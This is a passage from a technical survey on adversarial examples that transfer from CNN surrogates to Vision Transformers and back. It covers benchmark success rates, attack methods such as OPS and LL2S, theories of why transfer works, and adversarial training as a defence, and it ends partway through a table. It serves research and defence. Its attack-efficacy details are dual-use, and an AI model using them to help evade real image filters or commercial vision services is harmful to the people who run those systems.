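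The intuition is that a second network's loss surface resembles the surrogate's without matching it exactly. An image on a narrow peak for ResNet-50 may miss the corresponding peak for a ViT, whereas one in the middle of a broad plateau can tolerate some mismatch. But flatness is probably only part of the explanation. Qiu and colleagues prove that two earlier attacks, RAP and PGN, are special cases of theirs. All three aim for flat regions, yet on the benchmark's ViT RAP scores 23.8%, PGN 50.1% and Qiu and colleagues' attack 68.4%. RAP corresponds to using a single sample point, so some of the difference may come from averaging more gradients.

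Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Augmentation in Hypothesis Space*, start from a parallel between adversarial images that transfer and trained models that generalise. A model overfits when it has too few training examples, and developers often respond by adding altered copies of them. An adversarial image overfits to its surrogate, so their attack, OPS, in effect makes altered copies of the surrogate. *The Power of Decaying Steps* (2026), which combines OPS with a different rule for the step size, gives the averaged gradient as

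$$\bar{g} = \frac{1}{N_e N_p + 1}\left[\nabla_x J(f(x'), y) + \sum_{\delta}\sum_{op} \nabla_x J\big(f(op(x' + \delta)), y\big)\right]$$

Here $x'$ is the current adversarial image, $\delta$ runs over $N_e$ random perturbations, and $op$ runs over $N_p$ random transformations. The surrogate $f$ never changes, but transforming its input makes it behave like a slightly different network. The attack has to find a perturbation that fools all of these variants.

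It is unclear why OPS does so much better than related attacks. The next best of these, L2T, learns which combination of transformations to apply at each step and reaches 63.2% on the ViT. OPS also adds noise, and it may average over more gradients, since the benchmark doesn't equalise computation across attacks. Guo and colleagues report that OPS succeeds more often than earlier attacks and needs less computation. Computation matters less to a transfer attacker, who can finish the image before contacting the target.

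These attacks are much stronger than those of a few years ago. When Yu and colleagues tried nine attacks from ResNet-50 in 2023, the best fooled ViT-B/16 on only 13.4% of images. Success against CNNs also predicted success against ViTs poorly. LinBP was the strongest attack on VGG-16, fooling it on 91.5% of images, but it fooled ViT-B/16 on only 9.5%. The attack that did best on ViT-B/16 was less successful on larger ViTs, fooling the small ViT-S/16 on 21.6% of images and the large ViT-L/16 on 4.8%. The 2026 benchmark has only one plain ViT, so it doesn't show whether larger ones are still harder to fool.

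### Other surrogates and the reverse direction

Adding more CNNs helps the attacker less than one might expect. A plain ensemble attack on ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3 fooled the benchmark's ViT on 32.2% of images, compared with 14.5% for the momentum attack on ResNet-50 alone. OPS does nearly three times as well with a single CNN. Presumably the four CNNs share quirks that a ViT lacks, and averaging over the CNNs can't remove them. *TransferBench* (Brau et al., 2025) tested ensemble attacks in 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and also found that existing methods fail to generalise to the harder settings.

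Choosing a different CNN can help an attacker more. In the July study, Wang, Zheng and colleagues used OPS to fool ViT-B on 65.0% of images with ResNet-50 and on 92.8% with ConvNeXt-B, a newer CNN whose design borrows from transformers.

However, no single CNN is the best surrogate for every attack. Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026) describe an attack in *Latent Transfer Attack* that alters a compressed version of the image inside an image generator's autoencoder and then decodes it, which produces smooth perturbations. It fooled ViT-B/16 on 71.3% of images crafted on ResNet-50 and 93.7% of those crafted on VGG-16. For BFA, one of the attacks they compared it with, ResNet-50 was the better surrogate, with 49.5% against VGG-16's 30.4%. The figures for their own attack are not strictly comparable with the benchmark's, because it penalises changes beyond 16/255 but does not forbid them.

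The benchmark also tests the reverse direction, with ten attacks designed for transformer surrogates. One of them, TGR, fooled ResNet-50 on 57.9% of images. It suppresses extreme gradient values inside the ViT, which might otherwise tie the perturbation to details of that model. The strongest, LL2S, reached 76.8%. It comes from *Harnessing the Computation Redundancy in ViTs to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) and exploits redundant computation in the ViT. LL2S randomly drops attention weights, shuffles attention heads and switches off some units, and it learns during the attack which of these changes to make in each block. Like OPS, it gives the attacker many surrogates from one model. In the paper's trials, the attack still worked on the surrogate itself with up to about 40% of the attention weights missing, and moderate dropping improved transfer.

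The benchmark has no result for OPS on a ViT, so the 76.8% and 90.6% figures don't show that ResNet-50 is now the better surrogate. Yu and colleagues ran the same attacks in both directions between ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50, and the ViT was a much better surrogate each time. The success rates for the ViT and ResNet-50 as surrogates were 10.2% and 2.3% with PGD, 21.6% and 6.2% with momentum, and 36.7% and 7.1% with random resizing.

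### The dispute over the budget

Wang, Zheng and colleagues object that a perturbation of up to 16/255 can spoil the content of an image, in which case accuracy would fall on many models even if they shared no particular weakness. They point out that even plain PGD averages 78.5% at this budget when the surrogate is an adversarially trained transformer.

They therefore propose stricter tests. One cuts the budget to 4/255. Another keeps 16/255 but uses targeted attacks, because general damage to an image is unlikely to produce one particular label. The table shows their results with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, on 500 images that all the compared models classified correctly. The last column gives the share of images for which the attack made ResNet-50 itself predict the chosen label.

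| Attack | ViT-B, any wrong label, 16/255 | ViT-B, any wrong label, 4/255 | ViT-B, chosen label, 16/255 | ResNet-50, chosen label, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 3.0% | 1.4% | 0.0% | 99.4% |
| FAP | 11.2% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 73.0% |
| P2FA | 16.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 64.4% |
| BFA | 30.6% | 2.0% | 0.6% | 27.0% |
| MEF | 33.8% | 2.8% | 0.4% | 61.8% |
| AWT | 39.2% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 13.6% |
| OPS | 65.0% | 8.2% | 10.6% | 100.0% |

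OPS averaged 14.3% at 4/255 and 11.7% on the targeted test at 16/255 across ViT-B, Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B. Every other attack scored far lower on the targeted test.

The fall from 65.0% to 8.2% is inconclusive, because a smaller budget also weakens an attack that exploits a real shared weakness. In a linear unit, for example, a quarter of the budget produces a quarter of the shift. The PGD row is more informative, because PGD had the same 16/255 budget and fooled ViT-B on only 3.0% of images. Changes of this size therefore do little harm unless they take the right form.

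OPS may produce broader, smoother patterns that obscure the image more than PGD's do. Subtracting the OPS perturbation from the image instead of adding it could test this, because the change would have the same size and smoothness but the opposite direction. If the ViT's accuracy fell almost as far, damage to the image would be the more likely explanation. Neither group reports such a test.

The targeted results suggest that at least part of the weakness is shared. ViT-B output the attacker's chosen label on 53 of 500 images. ImageNet has 1,000 labels, so this would happen about once in 1,000 images if OPS merely scrambled the picture and the wrong labels were random.

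The average of 11.7% also understates what targeted attacks can do. Wang, Zheng and colleagues gave each attack only ten steps, which was too few for several of them, as the last column of the table shows. AWT produced the chosen label just 13.6% of the time on ResNet-50 itself, so its score of zero on ViT-B is weak evidence about transfer. In the February benchmark, Wang, Ge and colleagues gave targeted attacks 300 steps. L2T succeeded on 41.5% of images against the ViT and 84.3% against Swin, although OPS still reached only 13.0% on the ViT. *S4ST* (2024) presents an attack designed for targeted transfer, with an average success rate of 77.7% on a standard image set and 69.6% against three commercial services.

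The two groups also got different results at the same budget. OPS from ResNet-50 fooled the ViT on 90.6% of images in the February benchmark but 65.0% in the July study. It failed on 94 of 1,000 images in February and 175 of 500 in July. Both groups probably drew their images from the same 1,000 photographs. If so, at least 81 of them resisted the attack in July but not in February, so the July study's stricter choice of images cannot explain the whole gap.

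The July study lists a step size of a quarter of the budget, while the benchmark used a tenth, and the model weights may also have differed. Wang, Ge and colleagues note that newer public weights for ResNets are more robust than the old ones, so two studies can both use "ResNet-50" and have different surrogates. The figures from Shaar and colleagues are closer to the benchmark's. For BFA on the ViT, they report 49.5%, compared with 52.7% in the benchmark and 30.6% in the July study. A defender should therefore treat any single rate at 16/255 as uncertain by 20 points or more.

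The 4/255 limit is better for testing whether two architectures share a weakness, because the change is hard to see and errors are harder to blame on damage to the image. It also suits systems where a person looks at the images. But real attackers don't have to respect either limit. If only software handles the image, as in an automatic upload filter, a faint texture may not matter to the attacker, and 16/255 is the more realistic test.

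The larger budget is also better for comparing attacks. At 4/255, every attack except OPS fooled ViT-B on between 6 and 15 of the 500 images, too few to rank them reliably. Yu and colleagues found that the attacks that transfer best at one budget are not necessarily the best at another, so results at one budget can't replace results at the other.

Budgets in between have had less attention. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Commonality-Oriented Gradient Optimization* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks at 8/255 with transformers as surrogates. GNS-HFA, an existing attack, fooled ResNet-101 on 68.4% of images with Visformer as the surrogate. Visformer's convolutions may have helped the attack, but the result suggests that halving the usual budget does not remove the threat.

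If an attacker can make changes of 16/255, the defender should assume that an undefended ViT will mislabel most of the images, even if the attacker has only a public CNN. At 4/255 the risk per image is much lower, but the chance of at least one success grows with the number of images tried. With a success rate of 8.2%, an attacker who submits ten different images has a $1 - 0.918^{10}$, or about 57%, chance that at least one will work, assuming the outcomes are independent. A better surrogate than ResNet-50 would probably raise that chance.

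The results also show that plain PGD from ResNet-50 is too weak to be the only test of a defence, because it fools an undefended ViT-B on just 3.0% of images at 16/255 and 1.4% at 4/255.

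## Why a perturbation made on one architecture fools another

The simplest explanation of transfer is that the two models have similar gradients, so pixel changes that raise the surrogate's loss mostly raise the target's loss too. This similarity predicts how well an attack should transfer, but it doesn't explain why networks as different as a ViT and a ResNet would have similar gradients. To explain that, researchers point to patterns in the training images that any accurate model tends to learn, and to differences in how CNNs and ViTs treat fine detail.

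### Gradient alignment

Write $g$ for the gradient of the target's loss with respect to the pixels and $\hat{g}$ for the surrogate's. For a small perturbation $\delta$, the target's loss is approximately

$$\ell(x + \delta) \approx \ell(x) + \delta^\top g$$

The attacker cannot see $g$ and maximises $\delta^\top \hat{g}$ instead. If no pixel may change by more than ε, the best choice is $\delta = \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\hat{g})$, which is the FGSM step. The target's loss then rises by

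$$\Delta \ell \approx \epsilon\, g^\top \mathrm{sign}(\hat{g}) \;\leq\; \epsilon \lVert g \rVert_1$$

where $\lVert g \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values in $g$. The right-hand side is what a white-box attacker would achieve. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, give this derivation for several kinds of budget.

Suppose that, for a three-pixel image, the target's loss gradient is (3, −1, 2) and the surrogate's is (1, 2, 1). The surrogate's signs are all positive, so the attacker brightens every pixel by ε, and the target's loss rises by (3 − 1 + 2)ε = 4ε. An attacker with the target's own gradient would have darkened the middle pixel and raised the loss by 6ε, so the transfer attack gets two-thirds of the white-box effect.

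If the two models swap roles, the attacker brightens the outer pixels and darkens the middle one. The new target's loss changes by (1 − 2 + 1)ε, which is zero out of a possible 4ε. The same pair of gradients can therefore give good transfer in one direction and none in the other. The gradients have opposite signs only at the middle pixel, but that pixel accounts for half of the new target's total sensitivity and only a sixth of the other model's.

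If the budget limits the perturbation's overall length (the ℓ2 norm) instead, the share of the white-box effect that transfers is the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which here is 0.33 in both directions. Demontis and colleagues use this cosine to measure alignment. Because the cosine is symmetric, it can't explain why transfer is stronger in one direction without some other factor, such as the size of the target's gradient.

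In a real image, weak alignment can be enough for an attack to transfer. If the surrogate's gradient signs are right for pixels that carry 55% of the target's total sensitivity and wrong for the other 45%, the attack has 10% of the white-box effect. For a 224×224 colour image at 4/255, that effect is about 236 times the average absolute gradient, while random signs would typically give about 6 times.

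Demontis and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits and Android malware. The better aligned two models were, the closer a transferred attack came to doing as much damage as a white-box attack. Strongly regularised surrogates, whose loss changes less when they are retrained on different data, also transferred better on average, even with only 20% of the training data. The experiments included no ViTs. Demontis and colleagues also warn against comparing gradient sizes across different learning algorithms, so their measure of a target's vulnerability can't be used to determine whether a ViT is inherently harder to fool than a CNN.

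The linear picture does not fit the CNN-to-ViT results well. In tests by Shao and colleagues, white-box PGD cut the accuracy of ViT-B/16 from 75.7% to 48.9% while changing each colour value by at most 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, about a quarter of one colour level. If the loss rose in a straight line, a transferred attack at 16/255 could do the same damage with only 1.6% of the white-box effect per unit of change. But in the July 2026 study by Wang, Zheng and colleagues, PGD from ResNet-50 fooled ViT-B on only 3.0% of images at that budget. The two studies may have used different weights, but the gap is large. Either the gradients of the two models are almost unrelated, or any alignment between them disappears as the attack moves away from the original image.

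### The role of smoothness

A gradient describes the loss only near one point, so alignment there can mislead if either model's gradient changes quickly. *TRS* (2021), a paper on training ensembles whose members do not share adversarial examples, adds this to the theory. It calls a model β-smooth if moving the input by some distance changes the gradient by at most β times that distance. For a targeted attack with an ℓ2 budget of ε, the probability that the attack fools both models is at most

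$$\frac{\xi_F + \xi_G}{\ell_{min} - \epsilon B\left(1 + \sqrt{\tfrac{1 + \overline{S}}{2}}\right) - \beta\epsilon^2}$$

Here $\xi_F$ and $\xi_G$ are the models' average losses on ordinary images, $B$ is the largest gradient either model can have, $\overline{S}$ is the highest cosine between their gradients, and $\ell_{min}$ is the smallest loss either model assigns to the attacker's chosen label before the attack. A matching lower bound rises with the lowest cosine. Lowering β brings the two bounds closer, so alignment predicts transfer more reliably between smooth models.

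Under this formula, a defender gains little from changing only the angle between gradients. Making parallel gradients perpendicular reduces the bracket by 15%, from 2 to about 1.71. Two models can have perpendicular gradients almost everywhere while their decision boundaries, the surfaces where the predicted label changes, zigzag closely around each other. An image pushed past one boundary then usually crosses the other too.

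In the paper's experiments on CIFAR-10, an ensemble trained only to make its members' gradients perpendicular had 0.0% robust accuracy against white-box PGD at a budget of 0.01, about 2.6/255. Adding the smoothness requirement raised this to 50.5%. Some of the gain probably comes from each member becoming harder to fool, not from reduced transfer between members. But the smooth ensemble also did better against attacks from separately trained surrogates, keeping over 25% accuracy at a budget of 0.06 while every other ensemble kept less than 6%.

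The upper bound applies only while its denominator is positive, which requires a perturbation budget too small to reduce even the smallest loss in the formula to zero. Undefended ImageNet models almost certainly fail this condition at a budget of 16/255, since several attacks can make ResNet-50 output a chosen label nearly every time. The theorem shows what matters for transfer, but it can't predict the transfer rates in the CNN-to-ViT benchmarks.

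### Features that different models share

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace the similarity between models to the data. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled $y = \pm 1$, a feature is useful if $\mathbb{E}[y \cdot f(x)]$ is positive, meaning that it correlates with the label. It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst perturbation within the budget:

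$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x + \delta)\right] \geq \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature helps predict the label, but a small perturbation can reverse its correlation with that label. Standard training reinforces any feature that predicts the label, so a network learns non-robust features along with robust ones such as ears and tails. Two networks trained on similar photographs are likely to learn many of the same non-robust features, and a perturbation that reverses a shared feature would mislead both.

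To show that these features exist, Ilyas and colleagues assigned every CIFAR-10 training image a wrong label by a fixed rule, then perturbed the image slightly until a standard network predicted that label. To a person, the resulting images look mislabelled. A new network trained on them still classified 43.7% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The perturbations must therefore have contained real information about the classes.

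"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes training five architectures on images that had been perturbed with ResNet-50 toward a new class and labeled as that class. The architectures that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by ResNet-50's adversarial images. Five architectures are a small sample, and the work predates the ViT. The experiment could be extended by training a ViT on the ResNet-50 set and a CNN on a set made with a ViT. If shared features explain why attacks transfer better from ViTs to CNNs than the reverse, the CNN should learn more than the ViT. It would count against this explanation if a model learned nothing from a surrogate's perturbations but was still easily fooled by them.

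The targeted attacks that carried over from ResNet-50 to ViT-B are already some evidence that CNNs and ViTs share features.

Not every adversarial example works this way. Ilyas and colleagues cite Preetum Nakkiran, who built perturbations that fool one network but do not transfer and are useless for training another network to classify. This supports the link between transfer and useful features, but it also shows that a network can have its own weaknesses unrelated to those features.

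Robust and non-robust features may not be as separate as their definitions suggest. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that non-robust features rely on the same patterns as robust ones, and uses this to make targeted attacks that transfer well. If this is right, a defender would find it hard to remove the non-robust features without also damaging the robust ones that people recognise.

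### How many directions two models share

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured how many independent directions of attack two models have in common. Suppose the loss must rise by $\gamma$ before the model makes a mistake. Under the linear approximation, the largest number of mutually perpendicular steps of length ε that each achieve this is

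$$k = \min\left\{\left\lfloor \left(\frac{\epsilon \lVert g \rVert_2}{\gamma}\right)^2 \right\rfloor,\; d\right\}$$

where $d$ is the number of values in the input. An attacker with twice the budget needed along the gradient has four such directions, and one with five times the budget has 25. If the same rule held for the ℓ∞ budget, which Tramèr and colleagues leave open, raising the limit from 4/255 to 16/255 would multiply the number of directions by 16.

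Their experiments used MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. With two fully connected networks, which have no convolutions, an average of 44.28 directions fooled the surrogate, and 24.87 of those also fooled the target. With two CNNs, the averages were 15.18 and 2.24. Although few of the CNN surrogate's directions fooled the target on their own, random combinations of them did so 63% of the time.

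An attack's success within a small set of directions is weak evidence that models share structure unless it exceeds what the same number of random directions would achieve. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) shows that a random $k$-dimensional subspace of a $d$-dimensional space captures about $\sqrt{k/d}$ of a gradient's length. For 25 dimensions, this is 18% on a 784-pixel MNIST digit and 1.3% on a 224×224 colour image. Sitawarin and colleagues looked for low-dimensional structure in transferred perturbations because their defence depends on it.

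Two models can also be vulnerable to different perturbations. Tramèr and colleagues altered images of 3s and 7s so that the product of two central pixel values was negative for a 3 and positive for a 7. A quadratic model can use this signal, but a linear model can't. Before the change, attacks transferred between the two models more than 60% of the time. Afterwards, each model was still easy to fool, but perturbations made on one didn't work on the other. An attacker could fool both by combining the two perturbations, much as the blended-gradient attack does against the ViT and CNN ensemble.

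### Fine detail and attention

Any perturbation is a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies are broad changes in brightness across the image, and high frequencies are changes from one pixel to the next. Shao and colleagues ran white-box PGD on each model, kept only some of the frequencies in the perturbation, and measured accuracy again. The table shows their results for a budget of 0.01, about 2.6/255.

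| Model | No attack | Low frequencies only | High frequencies only | All frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 75.7% | 55.8% | 33.4% | 0.9% |
| ViT-L/16 | 79.2% | 50.2% | 47.5% | 1.8% |
| ViT-B/16 with a ResNet front end | 84.0% | 79.0% | 7.3% | 0.1% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 82.7% | 76.4% | 6.8% | 0.0% |
| ResNet50-32x4d | 77.6% | 59.0% | 3.3% | 0.4% |

The high-frequency filter keeps 36 times as many components as the low-frequency one, so comparing models within a column is safer than comparing columns. High-frequency perturbations reduce the CNNs' accuracy to almost zero, but the plain ViTs still classify a third to a half of the images correctly. Putting a ResNet in front of the transformer removes most of this advantage, which suggests that the advantage depends on how the network first processes the pixels. *Towards Building More Robust Models with Frequency Bias* (2023) cites similar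 findings that ViTs dampen high-frequency signals while CNNs amplify them.

ViTs and CNNs are vulnerable at different frequencies. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2022) reports that transformers rely more than CNNs on low frequencies and on phase, which is the position of each wave in the image, so attacks on chosen frequencies can hurt them more. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) likewise found that four common attacks on ViT-B/16, Swin-B and DeiT-B do their damage mainly at low and middle frequencies on CIFAR-10.

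Random shifting and resizing help attacks from CNNs transfer to ViTs, perhaps partly because they leave the attack with broad patterns, which are the kind ViTs respond to. Shifting a one-pixel checkerboard by one pixel reverses it, so averaging the original and shifted versions cancels it completely. A wave that repeats every 32 pixels keeps more than 99% of its strength under the same averaging.

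When the surrogate is a ViT, attention adds a complication. A self-attention layer outputs $Z' = AV$, where $V$ holds information from the patches and $A$ holds the weights for mixing it. A small change to the image affects the output in two ways:

$$dZ' = A\,dV + (dA)\,V$$

Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers*, drop the $(dA)V$ term when computing gradients, so the attack treats the attention weights $A$ as fixed. With ViT-B/16 as the surrogate and a perturbation budget of 16/255, this raised the average success rate on other models from 29.92% to 42.47%. They also divided the twelve attention layers into three groups and tested every combination of groups with and without their attention gradients. Success fell as they included the gradients of more layers. They conclude that these gradients lead the attack to exploit details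 of the surrogate's attention that other models do not share.

In *TESSER*, Guesmi and Shafique (2025) combine this idea with smoothing. Their attack cuts off attention gradients in deep layers, rescales the gradient for each patch, and slightly blurs the image before each gradient calculation. The blur hardly affects broad patterns but reduces a one-pixel checkerboard to about a third of its strength. They report gains over ATT, an earlier attack designed for ViTs, of up to 10.9 percentage points on CNNs and 7.2 on ViTs, with 12% less high-frequency energy in the perturbation.

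CNNs are very sensitive to high frequencies, yet removing them from a perturbation made on a ViT helps it fool CNNs. This is probably because each CNN is sensitive to particular fine patterns, and the ViT's perturbation contains different ones. The *TESSER* results support this only modestly, because the attack changes several things at once. Its rescaling step is also unclear. Guesmi and Shafique describe it as favouring the most important patches, but their printed formula gives those patches the smallest weight.

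### How well this explains the asymmetry

Frequency best explains why attacks usually transfer better from ViTs to CNNs than the other way. An attack on a CNN puts much of its perturbation into fine patterns that have little effect on a ViT, while an attack on a ViT gains less from using them. This explanation also fits the February 2026 benchmark, where attacks made on ResNet-50 fooled Visformer, a transformer with convolutions, more often than the plain ViT. However, Shao and colleagues present the link between frequency and transfer as an assumption. They tested transfer only with FGSM and did not filter the perturbations. A direct test would remove the high frequencies from a ResNet-50 attack, scale what remains back up to the full budget, and check whether it fools a ViT more often.

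Frequency doesn't obviously explain the lopsided transfer between ordinary ResNets and BiT models, which are both CNNs. Differences in training could matter as much as architecture. Shao and colleagues used public models that different developers had tuned separately, so their comparison can't separate the effects of training from those of architecture.

The attention results make the asymmetry more puzzling, because a ViT should be a poor surrogate if attention gradients make an attack specific to one model. Yet even plain attacks usually transfer better from ViTs than from CNNs. Like the class-token results of Naseer and colleagues, the attention results suggest that standard attacks make poor use of a ViT surrogate, so the true asymmetry may be larger than the 2021 measurements show.

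### What a defender has to cover

The attacker can choose any available model as the surrogate. For a set of surrogates $\mathcal{S}$ with gradients $\hat{g}_s$, the rise in loss that matters to the defender is the largest one:

$$\max_{s \in \mathcal{S}}\; \epsilon\, g^\top \mathrm{sign}(\hat{g}_s)$$

Protecting the target against one surrogate may do nothing about the others. In the three-pixel example, suppose the defender retrains the target so that its gradient is perpendicular to the surrogate's. Removing the shared component changes the target's gradient from (3, −1, 2) to (2.5, −2, 1.5). An attack from the same surrogate still raises the loss by (2.5 − 2 + 1.5)ε = 2ε, because the attack uses only the signs of the surrogate's gradient. An attack from another surrogate, with a gradient of (2, −1, 1), raises the loss by 6ε both before and after the change.

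More pixels give an attacker more directions to exploit. If two models share 25 perpendicular directions, as the fully connected networks on MNIST roughly did, blocking one leaves 24. A defender could train against attacks from many surrogates and hope that those attacks cover the directions a new surrogate would use. This works only if different surrogates tend to produce similar perturbations.

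The other option is to reduce $\lVert g \rVert_1$, which limits the first-order damage from every surrogate. The gradient must stay small throughout the region the attacker can reach, not only at the original image. In the *TRS* experiments, penalising large gradients only at the training images, alongside the perpendicularity requirement, gave 15.7% robust accuracy against PGD on CIFAR-10. Penalising the largest gradients found nearby gave 50.5%.

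## Vision Transformers trained on adversarial examples

Adversarial training is the usual way to keep a model's loss from rising quickly anywhere within the perturbation budget. Early attempts left ViTs with lower robust accuracy than CNNs, but better training methods closed the gap in 2022 and 2023. Adversarially trained ViTs now resist most attacks built on ordinary CNNs when the budget is small. However, the training makes them less accurate on unaltered images, and researchers have mostly not tested them against the strongest recent transfer attacks.

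### The objective and one training step

Adversarial training looks for the weights $\theta$ that minimise the loss on the worst allowed version of each training image:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\lVert \delta_i \rVert_\infty \leq \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x_i + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Each training step first approximates the maximum. With the weights fixed, the program runs a few steps of PGD on a batch of images to find a perturbation $\delta_i$ for each image. It then holds the perturbed images fixed and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on them, using the original labels. Because this update changes the model slightly, the program must compute new perturbations for the next batch.

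For a small budget $\epsilon$, the inner maximum is roughly the loss on the original image plus $\epsilon \lVert g \rVert_1$, where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Training therefore pushes down $\epsilon \lVert g \rVert_1$, which also limits the first-order increase in loss that a perturbation from any surrogate can cause.

Generating adversarial examples during training with a $K$-step attack raises the number of forward and backward passes per batch from one to about $K + 1$. Training therefore takes about eleven times as much computation with ten steps and about three times as much with two.

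A few steps of PGD may also miss the true maximum, so a model can do well against its training attack and still be easy to fool. Researchers therefore usually test with AutoAttack, a fixed set of three white-box attacks and one query attack. The ImageNet robust accuracies in this section were measured with AutoAttack at 4/255 unless stated otherwise.

### Getting a ViT to train at all

Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, adversarially trained ViT-B on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Starting from random weights, the model could not fit its training data, and its accuracy on adversarial versions of those images stayed at about 30%. Starting from a ViT pretrained normally on ImageNet raised the final robust accuracy by about 16 percentage points on average. Pretraining on the much larger ImageNet-21K did no better.

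Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, got a similar result on ImageNet itself. When they gave a small ViT standard training before adversarial training on the same images, its robust accuracy rose from 31.8% to 39.1%. This suggests that the benefit comes mainly from a better starting point, since the model saw no additional images.

ViTs also need gradient clipping, which shortens the weight gradient whenever it exceeds a set length. Without it, Mo and colleagues saw the gradient explode at the start of training, and ViT-B ended with 10.0% accuracy on both clean and adversarial CIFAR-10 images, the same as guessing among ten classes. With clipping, it reached 85.5% on clean images and 48.3% on adversarial ones. Swin-B trained without clipping but did slightly better with it, and clipping made almost no difference to CNNs.

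The choice of optimiser matters less. ViT-B reached 49.1% robust accuracy with plain stochastic gradient descent and 46.2% with AdamW, the usual optimiser for ViTs. Each optimiser used the learning-rate schedule that Mo and colleagues recommend for it.

They also tried two changes specific to transformers. Attention random dropping stops gradients from flowing through randomly chosen attention blocks, and perturbation random masking removes the perturbation from randomly chosen patches. They use both as a warm-up and report that each improves robustness. Wei and colleagues had already removed attention gradients from an attack to make it transfer better, so attention seems to cause problems for both attackers and defenders.

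### The dispute over augmentation

ViTs have little built-in spatial structure, so developers usually train them on heavily altered images, blending two photographs, pasting part of one onto another, distorting the colours or erasing a rectangle. Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022), in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, found that this practice hurts adversarial training. With heavy augmentation, XCiT-S, a small transformer variant, had 28.7% robust accuracy, compared with 35.5% for a ResNet-50. The transformer was more accurate than the ResNet-50 in standard training.

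They tried all sixteen combinations of four heavy augmentations on 100 ImageNet classes. Training with none of them tied for the best result and scored 3.84 points higher than training with all four. Their final recipe keeps only mild augmentations such as flips and crops. It also increases ε gradually at the start of training and applies stronger weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero. On the full ImageNet dataset, the recipe raised the small XCiT's robust accuracy by 13.1 points.

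One explanation is that adversarial images are already hard to learn from, so further distortion makes the task too difficult. Debenedetti and colleagues also found that short attacks worked better against a model trained with the light recipe, which would give the model harder examples throughout training.

Singh and colleagues argue the opposite, that heavy augmentation works if the model has had standard training first. The gain in robust accuracy was about five points for ConvNeXt, a modern CNN, but only 0.1 points for the small ViT. A version of that ViT with a different front end lost 0.3 points, so the dispute hardly matters for ViTs in a 50-epoch run.

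Heavy augmentation may be what makes long training worthwhile. Extending training from 50 to 300 epochs, with heavy augmentation throughout, added more than four points to both ViTs. Mo and colleagues saw no benefit from going from 40 to 80 epochs with light augmentation on small datasets, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to settle the question.

### A convolutional front end

For the front end, Singh and colleagues replace the matrix that embeds each patch with a convolutional stem, made of four small convolutional layers that each halve the width and height. A 224-pixel image shrinks to 112, 56, 28 and then 14 positions on a side, so the transformer still receives 196 vectors.

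With the full recipe, this change raised the small ViT's robust accuracy from 44.0% to 48.1% and its clean accuracy from 69.2% to 72.5%. The gain is somewhat surprising because Shao and colleagues had found that a ViT with a ResNet front end lost most of its resistance to high-frequency perturbations. However, their models had only standard training, and a whole ResNet is a much bigger addition than four layers. A front end that makes a ViT easier to fool after standard training may still be useful if the model is trained adversarially.

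The table compares models from the three studies.

| Model | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50-2 (CNN) | Basic adversarial training | 68.5% | 38.1% |
| Swin-B | Mo and colleagues | 74.4% | 38.6% |
| XCiT, best model | Debenedetti and colleagues | 73.8% | 47.6% |
| ViT-S | Singh and colleagues, random start, 50 epochs | 61.5% | 31.8% |
| ViT-S | Singh and colleagues, full recipe | 69.2% | 44.0% |
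| ViT-S with convolutional stem | Singh and colleagues, full recipe | 72.5% | 48.1% |
| ConvNeXt-T with convolutional stem (CNN) | Singh and colleagues, full recipe | 72.7% | 49.5% |

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) is a public leaderboard of models trained on adversarial examples. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) lists several of its leading ImageNet entries at the time. Swin-L, a transformer with 197 million parameters, came first with 59.6% robust accuracy, while ConvNeXt-L, a CNN of the same size and with the same kind of training, had 58.5%. The base-size versions had 56.2% and 55.8%. The order may have changed since, but the small gaps suggest that training and size matter more than the choice between a transformer and a CNN. The highest-ranked model on its list with a plain ViT body was the small ViT with a convolutional stem, in twelfth place.

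Finding a good training recipe also takes a lot of compute. Debenedetti and colleagues estimate that repeating their search with XCiT-S on all of ImageNet would have taken 2,632 hours on a TPUv3, a Google AI chip. Singh and colleagues used only two attack steps per batch, but their 300 epochs took roughly as much compute as 900 ordinary epochs, not counting the standard training that came first.

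### Transfer attacks built on ordinary CNNs

AutoAttack measures robustness against an attacker who has the model's weights. To measure transfer, Djilani and colleagues attacked leaderboard models at 4/255, using a WideResNet-50-2 with standard training as the surrogate. They count an attack as successful only if it changes the target's prediction, including for images the target already misclassified. The first four rows are transfer attacks. The LGV attack keeps training the surrogate at a high learning rate to collect several versions of it.

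| Attack | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-L | Swin-B | Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 1.7% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Random resizing | 2.2% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
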